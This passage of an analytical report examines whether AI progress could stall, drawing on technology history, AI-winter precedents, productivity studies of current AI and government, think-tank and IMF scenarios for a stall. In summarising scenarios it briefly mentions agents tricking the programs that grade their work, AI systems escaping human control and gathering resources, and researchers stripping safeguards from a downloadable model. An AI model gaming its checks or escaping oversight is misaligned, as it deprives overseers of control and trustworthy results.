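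People kept using cloning for other purposes. Breeders clone cattle and horses, pet owners pay for copies of their dogs, and a Chinese team cloned macaque monkeys in 2018, which suggests that primate biology is not an absolute barrier. Biologists also wanted to use cloning to make human stem cells. A team did so in 2013, but by then a simpler way of reprogramming adult cells had removed much of the need.

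Human cloning is the only one of these four technologies that nobody is known to have achieved, though one determined scientist could change that. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui broke a related taboo when he announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited. A court sent him to prison only after the babies had been born.

### The AI winters

AI research has had two long slumps, from about 1974 to 1980 and from about 1987 to 2000, though historians disagree about the dates. Both happened because funders decided that the research wasn't working, not because of a ban or public fear.

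The first slump in AI research followed several setbacks. In 1966 an American expert committee judged machine translation to be slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and the sponsor of the research stopped funding it after spending about $20 million. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British authorities that AI methods worked on toy problems but would fail on real ones, where the number of possibilities grows too quickly. Most British universities then abandoned the field. In 1974 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year for speech recognition at Carnegie Mellon University. The agency had hoped for a system that pilots could talk to, but the one it received understood words only in a particular order.

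The second slump followed a commercial boom. By 1985 companies were spending more than $1 billion a year on AI, much of it on expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists. The best known, XCON, reportedly saved the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation $40 million over six years. But expert systems were expensive to maintain and made absurd mistakes on unusual inputs. In 1987 the market for specialised AI computers, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed within a year as ordinary workstations caught up. Japan set aside $850 million in 1981 to build machines that could converse and reason like people, but closed the project in 1992 without reaching those goals.

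Many of the techniques stayed in use while funding fell. Speech researchers at Carnegie Mellon had worked on hidden Markov models, a statistical method for inferring the most likely words from sound, and later commercial products relied on them. By 2001 the speech recognition market had reached $4 billion. A planning program called DART organised military transport in the 1991 Gulf War, and by some accounts the savings repaid everything DARPA had ever spent on AI. Neural networks lost most of their support after 1969 and recovered in the mid-1980s, when researchers learned to train networks with several layers. In the 1990s, with AI out of fashion again, banks used neural networks from Bell Labs to read several million cheques a day. Today's language models are also neural networks. Researchers often avoided the label "artificial intelligence" and called their work informatics or machine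 learning, which made the field look less active than it was.

The historian Thomas Haigh denies that there was a first AI winter. Membership of the main American association of AI researchers nearly tripled between 1973 and 1978, from 1,241 to about 3,500. Funding cuts hit a few large laboratories while the rest of the field grew.

The sceptics of 1973 were right that the methods of the day would not scale to real problems, but this did not mean that AI would never work. Computers became cheaper, and an approach that funders had largely dismissed became the dominant one.

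### How often does progress stop?

AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) provides the closest thing to a base rate for stalled progress. It examines eleven measures of technical performance, such as the efficiency of farm tractors and the span of the longest bridge. These measures show 23 periods of progress, averaging 20 years, and 18 plateaus, averaging 21 years, so progress was at or near a standstill about 45 percent of the time.

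Some technologies stalled even after rapid progress. In the 16 years after the laser was invented, the brightest artificial light became ten billion times as intense, but the record then stood for 19 years. The longest plateau was in the greatest altitude people have reached, a record set in 1970 that still stood 53 years later.

These figures are rough. AI Impacts identified the plateaus by eye and took the measures from earlier collections that were not random samples. At least three plateaus were still going when the data ended, so the true average is longer than 21 years. The plateaus suggest that a stall in AI lasting decades would be quite ordinary, but because most of them ended, they offer little support for a permanent one. A plateau in one design may also matter little if another design takes over. According to Fisher and Severini, the inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that every individual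 technology levels off but argues that its successors keep the overall trend going.

Other collections cover technologies that people chose not to pursue. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back out of concern for harm to others. It has investigated nuclear power, cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and it lists eleven more cases as plausible but unexamined. Grace adds medical examples, such as a US ban on human trials of strep A vaccines that lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed some 500,000 people a year worldwide. Maas, who studies AI governance, has gathered about 160 candidate cases and notes that many need much more analysis.

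Such lists can't be used to calculate how often technologies stall or are given up, because nobody knows how many technologies people could have built. Clancy, who writes about research on innovation, presents the case for two opposing views. The first is that the range of possible technologies is vast and people explore it haphazardly, so most possible technologies remain unbuilt. The second is that the useful part of that range is small and inventors can reach it by many paths.

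Two opposing biases affect estimates of how often people give up technologies. Researchers looking for restraint may count technologies that failed for other reasons. Electric cars, for example, lost out to petrol cars in the early twentieth century. Some historians point to the petrol engine's masculine image, but batteries were also worse. On the other hand, we remember the weapons that governments built and forget most of those they dropped at the planning stage. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for Verfassungsblog, Maas argues that people have abandoned a surprising number of promising technologies that many contemporaries had thought inevitable.

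### Is AGI a similar case?

Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, argues that examples like nuclear power prove little, because people easily give up a technology when a substitute works about as well for nearly the same price. Nuclear power had such substitutes in coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric power. Mechanize thinks nuclear weapons are the better test, since nothing else could do what they did, and many countries built them. Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that this argument is unfalsifiable, because it counts any technology people build as decisive and any they give up as unimportant.

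Drago is right if we judge importance only afterwards. But we can often judge substitutes in advance. A utility in 1974 knew that coal plants worked, and an airline knew that passengers could cross the Atlantic in a jumbo jet instead of Concorde. Most would-be parents had alternatives to cloning. So Mechanize has a good point about these cases. Whether it holds for AGI depends partly on whether people working with tool AI could produce most of what AGI would. If they could, giving up AGI would be more like giving up Concorde.

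Nuclear weapons also show how strict a condition "never" is. Only about ten countries have them, far fewer than could, and governments abandoned most of the thirty-odd weapons programmes they started or considered. This is a considerable success in limiting the weapon's spread, but the bomb was still built. Likewise, a single successful AGI project anywhere would end a world without AGI. AI Impacts counters that preventing an invention is easier than preventing its spread, because copying is easy and most innovation happens in a few places that are hard to recreate elsewhere.

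Commercial value is a bigger difference. In its review of the lessons, AI Impacts says the main reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation is uncertainty about who could have captured the gains. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which nobody pays the utility for. An earlier Covid vaccine would have saved many lives but might not have sold more doses. AI companies charge their customers directly and have something to sell at every stage of development, whereas many abandoned projects had nothing to sell during years of work toward an uncertain payoff. AI's military uses add to the temptation. But advanced AI depends on costly equipment from very few suppliers, which is why many proposals to halt AGI focus on chips.

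Most of the worldwide pauses that AI Impacts has found lasted about 50 years. AI Impacts considers them useful evidence about a pause of 100 years and much weaker evidence about one of 1,000 years.

We can learn more from these cases about life after a technology stalls. AI Impacts imagines telling someone in 1978 that the United States would complete no newly started nuclear plant until 2023. That person might have assumed a nuclear war or an economic collapse was the reason, but neither happened. Other industries kept growing, as they did after Concorde and during the AI winters. This supports the view that society can lose an expected technology without collapsing, at least when the cause is cost, law or disappointment. We can't use these cases to judge a world in which a catastrophe ends AI research, because none of these technologies stopped for that reason. AGI could also do the work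 of almost every industry, so people could forgo far more growth without it than they lost when nuclear power stalled.

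## Trials and field data on the AI that already exists

If AI stopped improving today, existing systems would still spread, and people would keep learning what to use them for. Trials and field studies give some idea of how much change that would bring. Measured gains are large for single tasks, smaller for firms, and so far hard to find in national statistics. The best data come from software development, because programmers' tools record almost everything programmers do.

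### Programmers write far more code and ship a little more software

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months. The company measured productivity by counting pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

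The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes, a rough sign of bad code, did not rise.

AI may not have caused the whole increase. Developers started using AI at different times, so He and colleagues could compare each developer's change in output with that of coworkers whose AI use stayed the same that month. By this comparison, AI raised output about 1.5-fold. The rest of the doubling came from a rise across all developers at once in early 2026, and nobody can tell from the data how much of that rise AI caused. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only 14 to 18 percent, and neither result was statistically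 conclusive. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

The most useful finding for a world in which AI stops improving is that the gain depended on how much developers used AI. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. But developers who used AI did not pull further ahead of those who didn't after any of three major model releases. This suggests that heavier use of existing tools could raise output for some time without better models. The evidence is thin, though, because productive people may use AI more, and only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release.

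The company was also unusually well suited to AI. It did not limit spending on AI tools, and much of its code was new. Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in repositories started since 2022, but by 12 percent in older ones, which was too little to distinguish from zero. Banks and governments, which have decades of old code, would probably gain less.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The tools included autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that complete a task alone. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all of them.

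| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 percent, but releases, the versions people can install, rose by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. More new apps have appeared since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased in any of the four. More of the new apps fail to find even a modest audience. Either many of them are poor or users have not discovered them yet.

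These figures leave out software that companies write for their own use. A firm that used AI to improve its stock control software, for example, would benefit without releasing anything. AI's effect on useful software could therefore be larger than the measured effect on releases.

### Trials outside software

In an early randomised trial, two MIT researchers, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, gave professionals writing tasks such as cover letters and delicate emails. Those with ChatGPT took about 40 percent less time, and evaluators rated their work higher. Real work usually requires precise facts or knowledge of a company's goals, but these tasks did not, according to MIT News' *Study Finds ChatGPT Boosts Worker Productivity for Some Writing Tasks*.

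*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants with access to it worked about 25 percent faster than those without. On a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly, consultants with access were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. In a later trial of new product development at Procter & Gamble, one person with AI did about as well as two without it, a result that PYMNTS's *The Cybernetic Teammate* cites as a reason to rethink team size.

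Some of the best medical evidence comes from Sweden, where the MASAI trial assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support for the radiologists. With AI, radiologists found 29 percent more cancers and had 44 percent fewer scans to read. The system only reads mammograms, so health services could adopt it widely even if general AI never improved again.

An AI adviser given to small business owners in Kenya had no clear average effect on profit, because stronger businesses gained and weaker ones lost. Across all these fields, most measured gains fall between 15 and 50 percent, according to a review by Fruits and Stout that Demirer and colleagues cite. Most of these trials tested chatbots and autocomplete, so they probably understate what agents can do in 2026.

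### Little effect yet on wages or employment

Denmark has some of the best national data because researchers there can link surveys to payroll records. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard did this for 25,000 workers in eleven occupations that AI could affect strongly. Fisher (2025) reports in *Everybody's using AI. So why isn't productivity budging?* that AI saved its users an average of 2.8 percent of their working time, or about 13 minutes in an eight-hour day. Humlum told Fisher he was surprised that earnings and hours had not changed yet, given how quickly people had adopted AI.

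If every worker saved 2.8 percent of their time and spent it on equally productive work, output would rise by about 1.7 percent, assuming labour accounts for 60 percent of production. Spread over ten years, this gain would add less than 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. But the Danish surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before agents could complete long tasks, so the figure is too low for a freeze in December 2026.

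In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in American payroll records that employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. This is a possible warning, though higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring by technology companies may explain part of the fall. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, still saw no significant effect from AI on the American labour market as a whole in July 2026. His view carries some weight because his own chief executive had warned of heavy white-collar job losses.

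### Why the gains shrink

AI speeds up some steps in a job and leaves others to people, who then have more to do. At the company where pull requests per person doubled, the total rose 3.1-fold because the workforce also grew, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The company coped mainly by automating reviews. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote comments fell from 39 to 21 percent. This did not lead to more changes being reversed, but He and colleagues had no data on defects that take years to surface.

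Anthropic has the same problem in a more extreme form. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Staff wrote more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts per person. But even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so employees now spend time building tools to monitor the agents. Anthropic sells these agents and has an interest in reporting that they work, which makes its account of the reading burden more credible than its account of the gains.

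Time that AI saves doesn't necessarily become free time or higher profit. Axios' *AI boosts productivity for workers but could hurt them long-term, study finds* (2026) describes an eight-month study of an American technology company with about 200 workers, where AI increased workers' output without reducing their workload. The researchers warned that employers might come to expect this pace and burn people out.

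Firms also have to reorganise. If AI drafts a contract in ten minutes but the legal department meets once a week to approve contracts, the client may not get it any sooner. Managers would have to change who can approve what, which is slower and more contentious than buying software.

Finally, people must want the extra output. Demirer and colleagues cite Reimers and Waldfogel, who found that language models tripled the number of new books released on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while average quality fell. The time people have for reading did not increase to match. Demand should be less of a limit in fields such as medicine and legal aid, where many people go without help because they can't afford it.

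Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI's output and the human work that follows it are poor substitutes for each other, so even unlimited free code would increase the output of finished software only up to a limit. That limit depends on people continuing to do the later steps, and automated review has already begun to raise it, at some unknown risk to quality.

### Electric motors and computers took decades

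The data from He and colleagues cover 28 months, which is unusually long for research on AI but much too short to capture a full reorganisation. No trial of current AI can measure effects ten or twenty years from now. The best available evidence about those effects is how long earlier technologies took to produce theirs.

Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors provided only about 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not provide half until around 1920. Factory owners had working steam engines and little reason to scrap them. Many who did switch put one large electric motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines.

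The larger gain came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft, and build lighter, single-storey factories. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by about 5 percent a year in the 1920s, up from less than 1 percent a year in the previous two decades. The economic historian Paul David, who compared electric motors with computers in 1990, calculated that the spread of motors could explain about half of that acceleration.

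Computers followed a similar course. Intel introduced its first microprocessor in 1971, but in 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American output per hour grew about 1.5 percent a year from 1973 to 1995 and nearly 3 percent a year until about 2004, before growth slowed again. Researchers note that investment in computers paid off only where firms also reorganised their work and trained their staff.

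Electric motors are a closer precedent than computers for a freeze in AI progress. Motors were still improving in the 1920s, but much of that decade's productivity gain came from rearranging factories around a technology that was already decades old. Computers improved enormously while firms were learning to use them, and some of the productivity boom of the late 1990s came from making better chips.

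Frozen AI would probably spread faster than motors did, because a firm can start using it without a new building. But we remember motors and computers because they eventually brought large gains. These precedents show that gains can take a long time to arrive, not that AI must produce them, since anyone can excuse a disappointing technology by saying that its benefits are late. The precedents are also evidence against a sudden collapse in employment. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

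### How much office work could a frozen AI do?

Some AI researchers expect much more from existing methods. In 2025 Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken of Anthropic told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that office work could be largely automatable within five years even if AI progress stalled. Douglas said that "the current suite of algorithms are sufficient to automate white collar work", provided companies have enough of the right data. Bricken added that automating this work would be worthwhile even if developers had to teach the models every task separately. They argued that collecting the data would cost very little compared with the salaries companies pay for the work.

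Patel (2025) disagreed. He wrote in June that if progress stopped completely, less than 25 percent of white-collar employment would disappear. He argued that large companies used AI so little because language models don't learn on the job, not because managers were timid. A human editor who works for him gradually picks up what his audience likes. A model may improve during a session, but it loses most of what it learned when the session ends. Patel compared giving a model written instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student notes about what went wrong.

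Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, partly agreed with Patel in a reply. He too doubted that companies could automate office work on a massive scale without further progress. But he thought that most useful tasks had other obstacles, and that in programming the AI of 2025 failed mainly because it got confused or was a poor agent. He suggested that fairly simple additional training would solve the podcast tasks Patel had described.

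The two sides partly had different freezes in mind. Douglas imagined that algorithms would stop improving while companies kept collecting data and training models, so the models' abilities would still grow. His argument would not apply if abilities froze too. The two sides also counted different things. A company could automate a third of the tasks in every job and still need every employee, and people who lose their jobs may find others. Patel and Douglas still disagreed on one important point, as Patel expected more data to change little unless models could also learn on the job.

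Developers have since tried Douglas's approach on a large scale. They buy practice environments, which are simulated workplaces with documents, spreadsheets and a way of scoring the result. An expert in buying foreign companies, for instance, might design one to train a model in that work. This industry is now worth about $10 billion, according to the forum post *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026). Patel saw the spending as evidence for his own side, arguing in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) that if models were about to learn on the job, teaching them each skill in advance would be pointless, and if they weren't, AGI was not close.

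Results since then support each side on different kinds of work. In programming, agents now finish tasks that take a person a week, even though they don't learn on the job as people do, which supports Greenblatt. AI has improved more slowly at freelance work in other fields. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (April 2026) still put AI's failure rate on remote freelance projects above 95 percent. That rate has since fallen, but the best models still fail at most of these projects.

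Patel still thinks existing models are limited, though he has changed his mind about the future. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he forecast superintelligence by 2030 because he expects AI to automate AI research. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he called it "totally wrong" to think that GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. He said the model can solve famous mathematical problems but can't be his video editor.

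Nobody has tested either prediction properly, because progress did not stall. Models are much better than they were in mid-2025, so if progress stalled now, a larger share of work would be at risk. But the freelance results and the shortage of human reviewers make it unlikely that today's models could replace most office workers. It is much less clear what continued training with existing algorithms could achieve.

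*What happens to jobs if AI gets very good, very fast?* (Jassem, 2026) reports on Anthropic research into how sharply job losses could rise as AI becomes more capable. Forecasts that assume continued progress don't settle what would happen if AGI were never built. Field studies can help test their assumptions about how firms respond, but they can't measure the effects of models that nobody has built.

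### Technology a few years after a freeze

The same abilities would become much cheaper. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on its main AI coding tool reached $856 per developer per month in April 2026. If the computing cost of a fixed task fell by a factor of four each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the same use would cost about $54 per developer per month two years later. AI developers could also train smaller models to copy larger ones on particular tasks, so that a hospital could run a model on its own computers and keep patient records in the building. Human reviewers would not become cheaper with computing, so their time would make up a larger share of the cost.

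Businesses would probably use many specialised agents instead of one general worker. An agent that processes insurance claims could have access to the insurer's records, a fixed list of permitted actions and a person to refer unusual cases to. Such agents should work best where errors are easy to detect, as in bookkeeping, and worst where the employer can't say in advance what a good result is.

Robots would improve the least. Douglas attributes their slow progress mainly to a lack of data, because the internet contains vast amounts of code but no comparable record of how people move. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that the researcher Ege Erdil expects AI to control robots well enough by 2027 to fold laundry at roughly human speed. But Erdil puts full automation of the economy at around 2040. Both forecasts assume further progress. Without it, driverless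 taxis and warehouse robots could still spread, though companies would have to build and maintain every machine.

Criminals and governments would also keep the AI they have. Models that find security flaws can help attackers as well as defenders, and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. In well-maintained software, defenders might gradually gain an advantage, since a model that never changed would eventually run out of flaws it could find. Old routers and hospital equipment that nobody updates would stay vulnerable. Programmers would keep adding code, and if the trend at He and colleagues' company continued, people would read less and less of it before it went into use.

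## Scenario exercises and financial stress tests of a stall

Governments and think tanks use scenarios, which are detailed stories about how the future might go, to study how a stall would affect jobs, crime, share prices and relations between countries all at once, several years from now. Trials can't show this because they measure what AI does for one task or one company. Three recent sets of scenarios include futures in which AI progress stops or slows before 2030. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has also estimated what would happen if investors lost faith in AI.

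### How experts build scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) follows a method that the British agency developed in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They began with five "critical uncertainties", which are important factors that are hard to predict, such as how capable AI becomes and how widely people use it. They described two extreme but plausible outcomes for each, which gives 32 possible combinations. They then compared every outcome with every other and removed the combinations that made no sense, which left 13. The experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition treats the effect on jobs as a sixth uncertainty and rewrites all the stories because AI had changed so much in three years.

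The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, used a similar method. CFG's *The future of AI* contains five scenarios with two endings each, and the one called "Plateau" describes a stall. The team started with 25 factors and cut them to nine yes-or-no questions, which allow 512 combinations. They discarded most of these, then asked 20 experts from outside the AI industry to criticise the drafts.

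Two of the combinations CFG discarded matter for a stall. The team ruled out an AI arms race between the United States and China unless AI could greatly speed up AI research, because they thought governments would otherwise not care enough. They also left out futures in which anyone can download very powerful models and nobody misuses them on a large scale. They considered such futures plausible but less useful to policymakers. The calm rivalry between the great powers in "Plateau" and the disaster after the release of a powerful model therefore partly reflect choices the team made before writing the story.

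*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) presents the third set of scenarios, written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It covers four broad possibilities, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and draws on expert interviews, a review of research and extrapolation from measured trends.

None of the three teams gives probabilities. The British team left them out of its scope, CFG considered them but decided against it, and Hobbs and colleagues judged the evidence too weak to rule out any of their four possibilities. A set of five scenarios doesn't imply a 20 percent chance for each, since the experts chose them for variety and usefulness. Detail also makes a scenario more convincing but less likely, because each added detail has to come true. The OECD's categories have less of this problem because they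 specify little beyond how fast AI improves.

### What AI can do in each scenario

In the OECD's "Progress Stalls" scenario, the best AI of 2030 closely resembles the best AI of 2025, though it is easier to use and more widely used. Hobbs and colleagues rate nine AI abilities, including language, creativity and handling objects, on a scale where 5 is roughly human level. AI scored 2 or 3 on all nine in late 2024, and in this scenario it still does in 2030.

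Hobbs and colleagues also estimate the length of tasks that AI could finish at least half the time, measured by how long a person would need. They doubled the lengths for 2025, which gives four hours for programming and three hours for difficult mathematics, but only three minutes for using an ordinary computer to reach some goal. Progress could stall because larger models stopped getting better or because investors, the public or governments turned against AI. Their precedent is passenger aircraft, which got much faster between 1930 and 1960 and then stayed at about 500 knots. They think some useful new algorithms are likely by 2030, which counts against their own scenario. They describe only what AI can do, not its effects on jobs, growth, security and geopolitics.

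The British report has two scenarios in which progress slows after 2028. In "Slow Burn" the causes are limited computing power, a lack of good data for specialised work and the limits of current designs. In "Open Frontier" an international conflict disrupts the supply of chips. AI can do the same things in both. By 2030 it writes nearly all code and handles well-defined office tasks as well as a competent assistant. Skilled people remain better at strategy, negotiation and other open-ended work, and robots do repetitive jobs in controlled places such as factories.

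Neither scenario is a stall in the strict sense. Even the lowest capability score in the Government Office for Science scenarios means AI much more capable than the systems of mid-2026. Both scenarios also allow for a breakthrough in the 2030s, so they describe a decade of slow progress rather than a world in which AGI is never built.

"Plateau" begins in 2025. Developers run out of good training data, and their agents learn to trick the programs that check their work instead of learning to do the work. A trade war raises costs, American investment dries up, and by late 2026 progress has flattened. In 2027 a fictional company called FrontierAI tries once more, with a training run five times larger than that of any public model.

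In the ending "A bright winter", this run brings only modest gains. FrontierAI's chief executive mentions a possible AI winter in an interview, and AI shares plunge. In the other ending, "Decentralised mayhem", the run succeeds. A rival matches the new model within four months and releases its own version for anyone to download, and a group of researchers then removes the safeguards. The table compares the consequences.

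| | Slow Burn (2030) | Open Frontier (2030) | A bright winter (2029) | Decentralised mayhem (2029) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Losses mainly in junior and routine roles | Large layoffs in the most exposed industries, including some middle managers | Workers have time to adapt | Not described |
| Growth | Very small gain from AI | Considerable gain from AI | Many start-ups fail, but investment recovers during 2028 | Cyberattacks cost billions |
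| Security | Defenders mostly keep up with attackers | Attackers mostly stay ahead, and some AI systems escape human control | More cybercrime, but large organisations defend themselves well | Ransomware overwhelms shops, logistics networks and local governments |
| Geopolitics | The American lead may be narrowing | American and Chinese blocs, with conflict in East Asia | The trade war goes on, but the AI race loses importance | Western countries cooperate on cyber defence while great-power relations worsen |

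### A stall would still be disruptive, but how disruptive?

Even in the mildest British scenario, many office workers spend the day supervising several AI agents, and people who lose their jobs often have to accept much lower pay. Hostile governments use agents to argue with voters online before elections. Many young people rely on AI companions for friendship and therapy. CFG concludes that even wide use of existing AI would bring major social change.

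This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. All the teams were writing for policymakers who want to prepare for trouble and would have no use for a story in which little happens. "Decentralised mayhem" also supports the point less than its place under "Plateau" suggests, because the chaos comes only after a breakthrough ends the stall.

The two British scenarios are more informative because AI has the same abilities in both. They differ in how freely people can download good models, how much companies trust them and whether defenders keep up with attackers. In "Slow Burn", public opposition, legal liability and unreliable systems keep most companies from giving AI much independence, so productivity hardly rises. In "Open Frontier", companies adapt free models at little cost and let them do more. (The economic gain is "modest" in the summary but "considerable" in the full chapter.) If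 the scenarios are right, knowing what AI could do after a stall would not be enough to predict its effect on growth or employment.

So far the evidence on productivity is closer to "Slow Burn". Trials find large gains on single tasks and much smaller ones for whole companies, though companies have had little time to reorganise. The security predictions are harder to test. "Open Frontier" includes AI systems that escape human control, gather resources and become more capable over time, which is odd in a scenario where the leading developers can barely improve their own models.

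Few planners seem to take a stall seriously. When Britain's health department adapted the government's scenarios, it kept only the three in which AI progress continues or accelerates, and treated very capable AI as a given. A health service needs to be ready for such AI, but it could also plan too heavily around it, for example by training too few radiologists because it expects AI that never arrives.

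### Progress has already passed some of the predicted ceilings

"Plateau" was wrong about 2026. Progress has not flattened, funding has not dried up, and the recession that its American analysts consider overwhelmingly likely has not come. The IMF expects the American economy to grow by 2.3 percent this year (Kurtenbach 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). The CFG team did better on the details, correctly predicting in early 2025 that coding agents would be routine in software teams by mid-2026 and that AI would improve fastest where a computer can check the answer.

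The OECD's numbers went out of date even faster. Hobbs and colleagues published them in February 2026, using information up to October 2025. According to METR figures that the Government Office for Science cites, by February 2026 the best models could finish software tasks that take a person 12 hours, three times the length given for 2030 in the "Progress Stalls" scenario. By November 2026 models could finish about a week's worth of such work, more than the two days given for 2030 in the next scenario, "Progress Slows".

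The British report has a similar problem, as it gives two inconsistent rates of progress. It records that the length of software tasks AI could finish rose 180-fold, from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which is a doubling about every three months. Elsewhere it still says that task length doubles about every seven months, which would have produced only a tenfold increase over the same period. "Slow Burn" could still come true, because progress in it doesn't slow until after 2028. But some of the limits it sets for 2030 already look too low. For instance, its AI struggles to produce new insights, while real models have since proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

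These misses concern software and mathematics, where AI has improved most. AI remains much weaker at the open-ended work that all three teams expected to be difficult. Still, if progress stopped today, the world would have better AI programmers than in "Progress Stalls", and about as good as those in "Slow Burn" in 2030. Forecasts of disruption based on the AI of 2025 are therefore probably too low, at least for programming and hacking.

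### How much money is at stake

Planned investment has also outgrown the forecasts. Hobbs and colleagues cite a projection that the five American companies with the highest capital spending would spend a combined $736 billion in 2025 and 2026. Four companies, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, now plan to spend up to about $740 billion in 2026 alone, based on figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026).

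By late October 2026 these four and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total includes data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some items unrelated to AI. A company that stopped believing in AI could not simply cancel all these commitments, so a collapse in investment might take several years.

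The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the United States will spend more than $10 trillion on data centres and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032, according to *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). The spending would average 3.6 percent of GDP a year, making the boom larger than earlier American ones in railways, electricity grids and the internet.

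The world economy has come to depend on AI investment. A war in the Middle East has pushed oil above $100 a barrel, but the IMF's October forecast still puts world growth slightly above 3 percent because AI investment is offsetting the damage (Lawder 2026, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*). The benefits are uneven, with 32 countries accounting for 95 percent of global growth, down from 54 in the April forecast, according to Kurtenbach. South Korea's exports were more than 80 percent higher in September than a year earlier. Countries that sell chips and other equipment would be among the first to suffer if orders stopped.

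### What a crash would cost

The IMF's estimates have become more severe over the past year. In a scenario from October 2025, a moderate fall in AI share prices combined with tighter credit lowered world growth by 0.4 percentage points. In January, the IMF warned in *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026) that losses would be greater if technology companies also cut investment sharply and AI raised productivity less than expected.

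In October 2026 the IMF presented three new scenarios. In the best one, AI raises productivity, growth is strong and inflation stays under control. In another, AI works as promised but chipmakers can't keep up with demand, so inflation and interest rates rise for a while and the gains come later. In the worst one, AI or its profits fall far short of expectations. American investment drops, Asian exports suffer, share prices plunge and the dollar weakens. World growth in 2028 is up to 1.3 points lower than otherwise. The IMF stresses that these are not forecasts and, like the other teams, does not say which is most likely.

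The new figure is about three times the old one, but in 2025 the IMF modelled a moderate correction and in 2026 a full bust, so the danger hasn't necessarily tripled. The world economy would still grow by 2.1 percent in 2027, which is 1.3 points less than the 3.4 percent the IMF expects. The IMF expects rich countries to grow by only 1.9 percent that year, so an equal loss would leave them with 0.6 percent on average and push some of them into recession.

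The IMF's numbers make one assumption in "Slow Burn" look optimistic, though still possible. The scenario includes a crash in AI shares in 2028 that dries up credit and ruins many start-ups but doesn't cause a recession in Britain.

Economists often estimate the effect on jobs with Okun's law, a rule of thumb that unemployment in the United States rises by about half a percentage point for each percentage point of lost output. A 1.3 percent loss of US output would raise unemployment by about 0.65 points, or roughly 1.1 million people. The true number could well be higher, because the United States invests more in AI than any other country and would probably lose more output than the world average.

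AI shares could also crash without the technology stalling. The IMF's April *World Economic Outlook* (2026) points out that investment could fall even if AI raises productivity as hoped, because competition might keep AI companies from charging much. This happens in "Open Frontier", where cheap downloadable models ruin the leading developers' profits. If AI shares collapsed, we could conclude that investors had expected too much profit, but not that the technology had reached its limits.

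### How the losses would spread

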